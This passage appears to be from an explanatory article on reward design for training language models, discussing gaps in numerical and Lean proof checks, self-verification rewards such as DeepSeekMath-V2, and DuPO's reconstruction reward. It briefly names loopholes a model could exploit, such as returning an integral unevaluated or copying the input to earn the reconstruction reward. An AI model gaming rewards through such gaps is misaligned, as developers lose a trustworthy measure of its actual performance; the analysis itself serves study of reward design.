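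Mathematical checks have similar gaps. A numerical test of an integral could accept a response that returns the integral unevaluated, unless the rules forbid it. Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. AlphaProof trained on millions of problems that software had translated, so translation quality matters even when every proof check is sound.

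Some of the methods that He and colleagues call external also depend on a model's judgement. One is DeepSeekMath-V2, which uses self-verification as a reward. Their argument about compilers doesn't cover DeepSeekMath-V2 or their own Countdown experiment, because a language model gives the verdict in both.

For essays, advice and most conversation, no program can decide whether a response is good. Developers could check parts of a response, such as its length, citations or calculations, but training only on those checks would not reward improvements to the rest. Reconstruction rewards apply a little more widely. DuPO, another method that He and colleagues describe, rewards an output from which the model can recover the original input. This suits translation, where losing information is a fault, although a model could also earn the reward by copying the input. The reward suits summarization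 less well, because a good summary has to leave information out.
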